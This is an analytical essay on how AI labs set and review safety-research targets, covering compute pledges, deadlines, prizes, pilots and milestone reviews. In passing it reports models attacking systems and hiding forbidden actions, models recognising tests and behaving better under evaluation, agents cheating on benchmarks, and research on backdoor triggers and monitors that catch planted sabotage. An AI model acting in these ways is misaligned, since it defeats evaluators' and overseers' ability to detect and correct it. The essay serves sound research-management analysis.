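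The output half of the pledge had a similar weakness. OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This is a sensible standard for the finished work, but it gave the team no test to pass or fail before 2027.

The pledge also failed for lack of enforcement. The executives who refused the requests worked for the company that had made the promise, and no outsider had the figures or the power to overrule them. Former employees who criticised OpenAI risked losing their equity under their exit agreements, although Altman said the company had never enforced this and would change it. Better wording would have made the refusals more embarrassing but would not have reversed them. The lack of enforcement was probably a bigger problem than the wording, since managers who wanted to honour the pledge could have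 picked any reasonable reading and supplied the chips.

OpenAI has kept a promise that California's attorney general could enforce. An agreement they signed in October 2025 required OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to appoint, within a year, one director who does not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, acknowledges that this met the requirement but objects that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now separate from the company. Enforcement got OpenAI to do only what the agreement literally required. Appointing a director also costs far less than providing a fifth of the company's compute.

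To verify a compute pledge, someone outside the lab would need to see how the lab uses its chips. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who get access to some of the resources its researchers use. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but points out that Altman had promised employee-level access in September. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. A similar arrangement could cover compute if the pledge specified something the assessors could check, such as the percentage of chip-hours that named research teams use each quarter, excluding product monitoring.

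### Interpretability by 2027

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The bet, which is easily confused with the target, is about a much better tool and does not come due until 2030 at the earliest.

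The goal was ambitious for its time. Anthropic had found over 30 million features (combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to concepts) in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had found perhaps 3 percent. It had also run an exercise in which several teams found a flaw another team had planted, some with the help of interpretability tools.

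It is hard to say what would count as meeting Anthropic's goal of finding most of a model's problems by 2027. If a tool finds 40 problems, no one can tell whether that is most of them, because there is no complete list to compare with. "By 2027" could also mean by the start of the year or by the end. Anthropic could have set a firmer target by using planted flaws. For example, it could have required a team to find 80 percent of them and wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of clean models. Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, though.

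Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms inside models, but by December 2026 it favoured research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey gives several reasons, including that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read their outputs may miss more. He also notes that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

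The newer tools have had some success. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one that translates a model's internal activity into plain English. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, in 10 of 16 evaluations the tool picked up signs more than 5 percent of the time that the model suspected a test. In most of them, the model almost never said so. This is useful evidence that interpretability catches something transcripts miss, but it doesn't estimate the share of problems caught, which the goal concerns.

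Other researchers are less hopeful. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that neither interpretability nor testing models from the outside is highly reliable, and that labs should combine them. Its author later conceded that Amodei had claimed less than the post first suggested. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, in 2024 and 2025 different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. The field has since become more promising, but nothing in this record shows that Anthropic's tools reliably detect most problems.

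The goal specified a result but not a method, so the team was free to change its approach. It is harder to say whether the deadline had any effect. Lindsey attributes the new priorities to incidents and changes in the models, and these would have mattered without a deadline.

Anthropic did better with a narrower goal. According to its *Previous goals*, the company decided in February 2026 to achieve "world-class" internal red-teaming by January 2027, and declared this done on 6 October. To meet the goal, its own red-teaming had to produce more substantial findings than its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for getting past its safeguards. Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the human entries in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the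 other.

This goal had a clear opponent and a short deadline, which made success much easier to judge. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and it had set the goal because it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than the ones it could simulate at the time. Beating bounty hunters on eight questions is progress towards stopping such attackers, though "world-class" somewhat overstates the achievement.

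Anthropic can also change its goals. In May 2026, it moved the date of its "moonshot R&D" goal and decided not to set another goal on data retention, because it thought other internal processes would already push the work forward. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that even the commitments in Anthropic's main safety policy bind it very little. Publishing the changes at least lets outsiders notice when a deadline moves, and few labs could honestly promise never to revise a research plan.

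### The work that nobody measures

Even a target that everybody respects can do harm if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would have a reason to work harder, but also to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests leave out. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. Sometimes the employer should pay a fixed wage with no reward for performance, even if it can measure one task very well.

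Suppose that a safety team can spend its time either on raising a score on a jailbreak benchmark or on looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to test. The lab can measure only the score. Let $b_1$ be the value of an extra week on the benchmark, $b_2$ the value of an extra week of searching, and $k$ the number of weeks of searching that the team gives up for each extra week on the benchmark. If the score is a perfect measure of the benchmark work, the best reward per week of that work is

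$$\alpha = b_1 - k\,b_2$$

Suppose a week of either kind of work is worth \$10,000. If an extra week on the benchmark takes half a week away from searching, the reward for that week should be \$5,000, and if it takes away a whole week, the reward should be zero. The reward should be smaller still if the score is noisy, because the team's income would then depend on luck. Labs rarely pay researchers by the benchmark point, but a team that expects its budget or promotions to depend on a score has much the same incentive.

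This is one way to explain Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people usually summarise as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Even if the benchmark in the example is valid, the target does damage because the team stops searching. Cheating is a separate problem. Some of the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment cheated, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test.

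Deadlines can have the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts often reward builders for finishing on time in commercial construction but rarely in home renovation, although renovation delays are common and can badly disrupt the owner's life. Their explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get a careless job. Interpretability in 2025 was more like home renovation, because nobody had a good way to check whether a tool could detect most problems.

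One remedy, based on the model, is for an employer with two workers to give one of them the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and give the other the rest. A lab could set a red-teaming group a target score on known attacks, and give a separate group a guaranteed budget to look for unknown ones. A compute share suits this second group fairly well because it doesn't push researchers towards any particular result, but it gives managers a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

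### Prizes

The funder of a prize specifies the result it wants and lets entrants choose how to reach it. Anyone who qualifies can try, and the funder pays only for success. This works well when nobody can tell in advance who will succeed and when a solution is much easier to check than to find. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used prize contests for self-driving vehicles to attract a wide range of teams.

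Prizes do not necessarily make research cheaper. Suppose that twenty teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of solving a problem, and that an attempt costs \$25,000. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. If successful teams share the prize, it must be about \$780,000 for an attempt to break even on average. The funder then expects to pay \$500,000, the same as twenty grants would cost. The advantage of a prize is that it makes use of what the teams know and the funder doesn't, because a team that privately thinks its chance is 1 percent won't enter.

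In AI safety, prizes have worked best as contests to find a flaw. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a \$50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. The organisers knew the answer, so judging was simple. Bug bounties are standing prizes of the same kind. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks may make bounties less useful for that purpose, since it took 24 to 48 hours to match results that had taken people weeks or months. But the bounties gave Anthropic a human baseline for the system, and the company will need new bounties if attackers learn new techniques.

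Prizes could also suit AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. A funder could ask entrants to build a supervisor from a weak model and pay the first team whose supervisor catches a stated share of a stronger model's planted sabotage within a fixed compute budget. Engineers can also specify in detail a hardware device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them, so a funder could promise to buy a certain number from whoever makes one that works.

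A prize for "solving alignment" would be much harder to run. A panel of experts would have to decide whether somebody had won, which raises the same difficulty OpenAI had of convincing the whole field. A funder could pay for smaller steps instead, but would have to know beforehand which steps matter.

Many teams can't afford to wait for prize money. If a project needs thousands of chips or an unreleased model, a prize mostly attracts the large labs that already have them. Public contests are a bad idea when the winning entry would be dangerous, such as a reliable way to get help with a biological weapon. Prizes also give teams little reason to publish what didn't work, which is a serious loss in safety research because another lab may be relying on the same method.

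### When to fix a target

Before a lab announces a target, it should ask a few sceptical outsiders to apply it to some imaginary results. If they disagree about which results pass, the target is too vague, and the lab can claim success whatever happens. If they agree, the lab should identify the work a team would drop to hit the target and give that work to other people with their own budget. Someone other than the person controlling the budget also needs to see the results and be able to impose consequences for failure.

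The deadline should fall while the target still matters. For a test of existing safeguards, this may mean within several months. For research on future models, the lab often cannot know how long the target will matter, and it should publish its reasons whenever it moves the deadline.

When researchers cannot yet describe success, a minimum share of compute is usually a better target than a deadline or prize, provided that the lab defines what counts toward the share and lets an outsider check. The minimum keeps a product launch from taking compute away from exploratory work. The team still has to decide which projects should get the compute, and early results will be a better guide to that than any target set in advance.

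## Staged experiments: paying for a small test before a large project

Before committing to a large project, a lab can often pay a fraction of the full cost for a pilot, which is a small version of the project or a test of its most doubtful assumption. The lab then uses the result to decide whether to fund the rest. The pilot is worth its cost only if some result would change that decision.

### What the option to stop is worth

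Suppose a safety project costs 10 units of money and has a 10 percent chance of success. The lab values a success at 80 and a failure at nothing. If the lab must fund the whole project or none of it, it should turn the project down, because the expected gain is $0.1 \times 80 - 10 = -2$.

Now suppose the lab can spend the first 1 of the 10 on a pilot. Of the projects that would work, 90 percent pass the pilot, but so do 20 percent of those that wouldn't. Out of 100 such projects, 10 would work and 9 of these pass, along with 18 of the 90 that wouldn't work. That leaves 27 projects, a third of which will succeed. Finishing one of them costs another 9 and brings in about 26.7 on average (a third of 80), so the lab should continue. Only one of the 73 projects that fail the pilot would have worked, so the lab should stop them all.

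| | Spent on 100 projects | Successes | Value of successes | Gain per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund every project whole | 1,000 | 10 | 800 | −2 |
| Pilot passes 90% of good projects | 343 | 9 | 720 | 3.77 |
| Pilot passes 50% of good projects | 307 | 5 | 400 | 0.93 |

With the better pilot, the option to stop turns a loss of 2 per project into a gain of 3.77, so it is worth 5.77 per project. The lab saves 9 on each of the 73 projects it stops, but loses the one success it stops by mistake.

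The same calculation works for other numbers. Let $K$ be the full cost, $c$ the part of it that pays for the pilot, $r$ the chance of success and $V$ the value of a success. If the pilot passes a share $g$ of good projects and a share $b$ of bad ones, the expected gain is

$$r g V - c - \left[r g + (1-r)\,b\right](K - c)$$

The last row of the table shows what an overly strict pilot costs. Labs can easily overlook this cost because nobody sees that a cancelled project would have succeeded. Still, a pilot doesn't have to be very accurate. With the other numbers unchanged, it pays for itself if it passes at least 37 percent of good projects. A pilot that passes 90 percent of good projects can also pass up to 66 percent of bad ones before the lab starts to lose money.

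The value of 80 is harder to defend than the pass rates because it depends on $d$, how much a working method reduces the chance of harm, which pilots rarely measure. Staging does let a lab work with a rougher estimate, since a pilot lowers the value a success must exceed to justify the project from 100 to 38. But if plausible values run from 8 to 400, the lab still can't tell whether to start. The calculation also counts a failure as zero, although a safety method that fails after people have come to rely on it can cause damage far greater than what the project cost.

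### When to pay for the next stage

Many projects have more than two stages, and the funder learns something from each one. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a rule for a funder who can review a project at any moment. Let $C$ be the expected cost of finishing the project, $\mu$ the expected benefit from finishing it, before subtracting that cost, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The funder should continue if

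$$C \le \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,\right], \qquad Y \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

To calculate the right-hand side, take a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, keep only the part above $\mu$, and find its average. The rule leaves out money the funder has already spent, since stopping won't bring it back.

Suppose finishing a project costs 10. If $\sigma$ is 5, the funder should continue only if the expected benefit is at least 7.9. If $\sigma$ is 10, an expected benefit of 3.0 is enough. If $\sigma$ is 20, the funder should continue even when the expected benefit is as low as −10.4, which means that finishing the project would do harm on average. This is because the funder is paying only for the next stage and will finish the project only if the results improve. The threshold drops below zero once $\sigma$ is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost.

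Roberts and Weitzman give the example of an oil company considering a well that would probably lose money. The company can learn a lot from a cheap seismic test, even though the test doesn't change how much oil is in the ground. It may therefore be worth running the test and drilling only if the result is encouraging.

A funder who can choose the order of the stages should start with those that remove the most uncertainty per unit of cost. Aircraft makers test small models in wind tunnels before building full-size aircraft. Similarly, a safety team planning a monitoring system for AI agents could first check whether a monitor can recognise the bad behaviour in a few hundred old transcripts. If it can't, the team avoids the engineering work of building the full system.

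The exact thresholds depend on assumptions that safety research probably doesn't meet. Roberts and Weitzman assume that benefits follow a bell curve and arrive only at the end, and that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. They chose the last assumption partly because it gives a neat formula, and they admit that little is known about how uncertainty falls in real projects. They also leave out sudden breakthroughs. A lab would struggle to estimate $\sigma$ for a safety project, but it can still use the rule's main implication, that great uncertainty is a reason to fund a cheap next stage but a poor reason to commit to the whole project.

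### The venture capital record

Venture capital returns suggest how hard it is to pick winners in advance. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for their investors. The 6 percent that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total gross returns. These figures rely on estimates of what many of the companies were worth at the end, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

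They also obtained the private records of one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The firm's partners had scored each startup when they first invested in it. The correlation between these scores and eventual returns was only 0.1, and the big winners had scored about the same as the failures. The partners had presumably rejected the worst proposals already, so their scores might have predicted returns better across all applicants. But among proposals that all seemed worth funding, experienced investors could hardly tell which would do well.

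The evidence is less clear on how much staging itself contributes to the returns. Kerr and colleagues compared venture-backed companies with others that had started in the same industry and year with the same number of employees. By 2007, 75 percent of the venture-backed companies had closed, against 66 percent of the others. The surviving venture-backed companies employed 364 percent as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the surviving companies in the other group employed 67 percent as many as theirs had. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that venture investors may have found better companies. Investors also supply money and advice as well as the threat of ending funding.

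Stopping a project is also harder in a large company than in a venture firm. Managers worry about their careers if their projects end, and a rich company can always find a little more money. Venture investors work outside the startup, and they often bring in a new investor at each round so that someone with no stake in the earlier decisions judges it. Some of the best venture firms abandon an unusually large share of their projects. Kerr and colleagues add that organisations unable to stop projects tend to choose less experimental ones from the start. A safety team inside a large lab is more like the large company than the venture firm, so paying its budget in instalments won't help much unless the lab actually withholds some of them.

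Unlike safety funders, venture investors also eventually learn what a startup was worth, from whether anyone buys it. Even with this advantage, they avoid fields where early tests are expensive. After losing money on solar power and biofuels, which companies have to prove in large plants, venture firms moved towards energy software. Safety methods that a lab can test only by training a very large model are also expensive to test early. Cheaper tests can open up such a field, as when the nuclear company TerraPower used supercomputers to simulate a new reactor before building one.

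### How Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described how it decided to scale back a large line of research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and then to rebuild the original activity from those features.

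Google DeepMind's team first decided to expand its work on sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It hoped the tool would eventually make any part of a model's activity readable, which would have made much other interpretability work easier.

According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team then spent much of 2024 on the method. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity from a small number of features. New designs improved this score, and the method still ran on the largest models. But a perfect score was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a better but imperfect score meant. The team now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether its original hope was justified.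 Its many early results could not have given it a reason to stop, because no score counted as too low.

The second decision was to test the tool against simpler methods on practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly when researchers used them for "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

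In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a related set of tests with probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity. They looked for difficult conditions where sparse autoencoders should have an advantage. The tool sometimes won on a single dataset, but they found that adding it to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was one of the authors, so the study isn't fully independent confirmation. But he and his co-authors had wanted the tool to win, which makes the negative result more credible.

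Their experience also shows how a pilot can pass a bad project. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they had worked hard on a simpler method. Comparing a project against a poorly developed alternative raises $b$, the share of bad projects that pass. In the worked example, raising $b$ from 20 to 60 percent cuts the expected gain from 3.77 to 0.53. Spending a few more days on the simpler method can therefore be one of the most valuable uses of time in a pilot.

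The third decision was to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Google DeepMind decided that the tool's successes didn't justify the amount of effort going into it across the field. Sparse autoencoders had helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, including a hidden goal that another team had trained into a model. Google DeepMind also mentions a study in which sparse autoencoders made better detectors of personal information, although a simpler method did better when the data were all in English.

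The team now ties each project to a task that can show whether the work is useful, and tries the simplest methods first. For open-ended research, it aims to find signs within two weeks that an idea is promising, and drops the idea if there are none. It recommends setting this time limit in advance and discussing the result with someone outside the project. Researchers who want more time but still have no suitable task should get at most one extension, with its own time limit.

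An experiment at Anthropic has since supported the preference for simple methods. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers reduced this awareness by "steering", which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Simple steering did better than more complex methods, as Neel Nanda (2025) also emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't beat it despite years of work on them. The pattern itself might have encouraged bad behaviour, which would partly explain the rise, though Google DeepMind doubts this.

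A critique of the new approach on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores end up pursuing the scores. It also objects that newer tools for putting a model's activity into words may describe reasoning the model did not do. The critique is a fair warning about judging a tool by a single task, but it is a weaker defence of the earlier programme, whose researchers also pursued a score, and one that was harder to interpret.

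Google DeepMind's team was probably right to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders given the evidence it had, and it could have done so sooner. The team didn't report in its account how much staff time or compute the programme used, so outsiders can't calculate what an earlier stop would have saved. Google DeepMind says it would still welcome work on sparse autoencoders that aims at a useful task, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

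### Automated researchers make pilots cheaper

AI agents can now run some early tests very cheaply. In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues asked agents to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, tried it on a small model and shared its score with the others. A method failed automatically if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

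For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours to work on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and they took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips and the initial literature review. A human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

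The humans were at a disadvantage, though, because they couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. The agents' best scores were also partly luck, since each was picked from so many attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both made the model safer and preserved its abilities, so the agents had only weak human results to compete with. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at leading labs might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. In a fairer test of human guidance, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

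Cheaper pilots help a lab mainly by letting it test more ideas. In the worked example, cutting the pilot's cost from 1 to 0.1 adds only 0.9 to the expected gain. But a lab that tests everything will test many weaker ideas, so those that pass are less likely to be good. If only one idea in 100 would work, and the pilot is as accurate as before, just 4 percent of the ideas that pass are good. Finishing one would return about 3.5 on average but cost another 9, so the lab should stop even after a pass.

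A second test can make up for this. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 17 percent of the ideas that pass both are good, and finishing an idea that passes both brings in about 13.6 on average. Chen and colleagues used several tests in this way, checking the leading methods first on a benchmark the agents had never seen, then on an automated audit in which another AI tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns, and then on larger models. They also found that when agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

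This works only for failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks where people struggle to judge the answer, AI agents may produce convincing research with serious errors that neither the people nor the agents notice. A lab wouldn't know how many bad projects had passed their pilots, and might become more confident with every mistaken pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such work. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through heavy further training on other tasks.

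Some pilots will stay expensive, because a half-hour training run won't reveal a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI systems to forecast which experiments will succeed, when to stop one early, and which quick measurements predict results that take longer to get. Labs could start collecting the training data now by recording what each pilot showed and how the full project turned out. They would also have to finish a few projects that failed their pilots, or they would never learn how many good projects they were stopping.

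### Pilots on today's models

A safety method may pass every test on today's models and then fail on a much stronger one. Suppose that "success" in the worked example means working on today's models, and that only half of the successful methods also work on the later models that matter. The value of 80 depends on the method working on those later models, so the expected gain falls from 3.77 to 0.17. If the share is below about 48 percent, the pilot no longer pays for itself.

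Even a pass on a stronger model can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did. A pilot can also make a good method look bad. For instance, a method that relies on a model checking its own reasoning may fail on a small model that reasons badly but work well on a larger one.

The best response is to add a stage that tests the method on a stronger model. Suppose this stage costs 2 of the remaining 9 and the test is perfectly accurate. In the example where half of the methods fail to carry over to stronger models, the extra stage raises the expected gain from 0.17 to about 1.75, because the lab no longer finishes projects that work only on weak models. Real tests are less accurate, so 1.75 is an upper limit, but the increase is large enough that an imperfect test could still be worthwhile.

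A lab can run this stage on its own unreleased models. In the trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version after all of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than the model it was training, so the trial resembles a lab using its current model to help align the next one. This was only one trial, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit score that the researchers reported.

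A pilot can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and for some problems Google DeepMind recommends waiting. It considers detecting deception very important in models that reason in numbers instead of words, but it is too unsure what these models will look like to study the problem productively now. Waiting makes sense only if researchers will have enough time to study such models before they are widely used. A cheaper precaution is to keep the code and data from failed pilots and rerun the promising ones whenever a new model appears.

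### Theory and other slow research

Theoretical work often produces little that a funder can test in its first year. A mathematician may need a long time to find out whether an idea leads to a proof, and even a month before the outcome, an attempt that will succeed may look much like one that will fail. Roberts and Weitzman's analysis shows why staging does little for such projects. If uncertainty falls more slowly than the remaining cost, the funder will have spent most of the money before it learns much, so a large project is worth starting only if its expected benefits are at least close to its full cost.

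Theoretical work can still be worth funding. Suppose a theoretical project costs 10 and has only a 1 percent chance of success, but a success would be worth 10,000. Funding the whole project without a pilot gives an expected gain of 90. A pilot that recognises only half of the good projects, and passes 20 percent of the bad ones, would cut the gain to about 47. If a lab believes these numbers, it should skip the pilot and pay for the whole project. But anyone can justify almost any project by assuming that success would be valuable enough. A lab can limit the damage by setting aside a fixed sum for such projects and making them compete for it.

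Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's new approach, argues that researchers can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would change, especially before developing them. He worries that asking for a practical benefit within ten years steers people away from such breakthroughs. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both claims can be true, because rare discoveries may account for much of the value. But examples like Newton leave out everyone who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing, so a funder can't use them to decide how much to spend on such people.

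Members of Google DeepMind's team disagree about how much weight to give curiosity-driven research. The team thinks that part of the field should do it, but that too many researchers already prefer it. The team also suggests that even work aimed purely at understanding can produce an early test. If researchers think they have found the part of a model that controls refusals, they can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful requests, and then test that prediction. A theorist could first look for a counterexample or try to prove a simple case. Failure to prove the simple case is a useful warning, but success is weaker evidence about the general problem.

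Short stages can also push researchers towards projects that give quick results. One project by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character, and then asked the practical question of whether strengthening it would make the model harder to trick. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had started by looking for a task. A strict two-week limit could also have ended the project before the team found the pattern.

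Google DeepMind replies that two weeks is when researchers check on a project, and that they may continue if they see progress or still have ideas. It also accepts longer periods for research with slower experiments, such as designing new types of model. It attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. Other teams can't count on either. This is reasonable, but a researcher who has to defend a project every two weeks may avoid slow projects from the beginning, and a record of stopped projects would not include those that were never started.

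The same thing can happen across a whole field. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, conclude that the costs of testing ideas in stages can change the amount and kind of innovation. Venture capital's retreat from solar plants is one example. A lab can reduce the pressure by making each stage long enough for an informative experiment, so a project on prompts might get two weeks and one on training methods six months. It should also judge researchers over several projects, because people who fear losing their jobs over one failed pilot will choose pilots that can't fail.

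Even when a project passes its pilot, the money for the next stage may have gone elsewhere. Investors call this financing risk, and according to Kerr and colleagues it affects the most experimental projects most because they need new funding most often. Larger instalments would reduce the risk, but they would also make the option to stop less valuable. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar problem with its requests for extra compute. A lab can avoid much of this risk by reserving the money and chips for later stages when it approves the pilot, and releasing them to other projects only if the pilot fails.

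## Milestone review by expert judgement

An early result alone rarely shows whether a project should get its next instalment of funding. Suppose the pilot of a monitoring tool catches 60 percent of planted sabotage when the team had hoped for 80. The idea may be wrong, or the first version may have a bug that would take a week to fix. In a milestone review, experts study the work and judge which it is. Experts can assess results that nobody thought to specify beforehand, but they disagree with one another, and some work for the lab whose project they are judging.

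### The review cycle

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, makes awards averaging \$2.3 million and reviews its projects every quarter, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The researchers and a programme director first agree on a budget, a timetable and technical milestones. For each review, the researchers send in a status report and meet the director, who rates the project green, yellow or red. A green project is on track. A yellow one has missed milestones but can recover, and a red one has missed major "go/no-go" milestones and may not recover.

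The director also tries to find out what the researchers have learned. If they missed a milestone because it was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or drop it. If they met it easily, the director may make the next one harder. Directors come from universities, companies or other parts of government and usually stay for three years. The National Academies explain that directors must by law recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. The head of the agency then decides whether to end them.

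A lab could run much the same cycle for safety research. Before each stage, the team would write a page stating the question it wants to answer, the results it expects and the results that would make it give up. At the review, it would hand in that page unchanged, along with its results, a list of every experiment it ran, the cost of the next stage and the best simple alternative it tried. The reviewers should also get raw material the team didn't select, such as 50 transcripts drawn at random, because researchers can pick flattering examples without meaning to.

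The panel needs someone who knows the method, someone from a team that would have to use the result, and someone from outside the lab. None of them should report to the project's leader or gain from its budget. They should write down their judgements before they meet, so that the most senior person doesn't decide for everyone.

If the panel lets the project continue, the lab releases the next instalment and the team writes a new page. If the panel redirects it, the team gets a new question. A team that changes its question at every review can never fail, so the lab might allow one change and treat the next as a new proposal that competes with others. If the panel stops the project, the team should have time to write up its findings and store the code and data. The lab also has to name the person who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks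 often leave this unclear, even for major decisions such as pausing development.

### Wording a milestone so that a project can fail it

A qualitative milestone describes something that the team should be able to explain or do, without reducing it to a score. It is easy to write one that any outcome would satisfy. Take an interpretability project that wants to find out how a model represents the suspicion that it is being tested. This would be a bad milestone:

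> By 30 June, the team will have made substantial progress in understanding how the model represents evaluation awareness and identified promising directions for further work.

A competent team will meet this milestone whatever happens, because six months of work on almost any subject brings some understanding and plenty of ideas. If two reviewers disagree about whether the progress was "substantial", they have nothing to check it against. This would be a better one:

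> By 30 June, the team will identify the internal activity that it believes makes the model treat a conversation as a possible test. It will write down how suppressing this activity should change the model's behaviour in 20 new conversations, and which results would refute its explanation. Two reviewers from outside the team will approve these predictions before anyone runs the experiment. The milestone fails if a refuting result occurs, if someone who has read only the model's transcripts predicts the changes equally well, or if the team has no explanation to submit.

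The reviewers still have to judge whether the predictions are bold enough to be worth testing. But the team can now fail, even if it has worked hard and learned a lot. The comparison with someone who reads only transcripts matters because an explanation can sound impressive but add nothing to what a simpler method would have found, as happened with sparse autoencoders.

A failed milestone doesn't have to end the project. The team might discover that the suspicion is spread across many parts of the model, and the reviewers might think this is worth following up. The reviewers would then have to say openly that the milestone had failed and give a reason for continuing.

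Milestones can also be too hard. If the reviewers think that even a good project has only a 5 percent chance of passing, they learn almost nothing from a failure. They should look for a milestone that good projects would usually pass and bad ones usually wouldn't.

### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

ARPA-E's directors change projects often but seldom stop them. According to the National Academies' assessment, at least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't separately record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, budgets grew by \$0.2 million and projects ran half a year longer than planned. ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, which is either 6 or 11 percent of completed projects, because the assessment gives the number completed as 440 in one place and 234 in another.

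Directors rated projects green in 55 percent of quarters, yellow in 38 percent and red in 7 percent. A project rated red stayed red the next quarter 66 percent of the time, moved up to yellow 29 percent of the time and moved up to green 5 percent of the time. Around 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter, so most projects that got into serious trouble were allowed to continue.

The agency has no rule that automatically ends a project after a certain number of red quarters, and some projects ran to the end despite several in a row. The National Academies defend this discretion because a project may fall behind for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as the lead researcher's illness. Directors didn't stop projects arbitrarily, since all but three of the terminated projects had a red rating in their last quarter.

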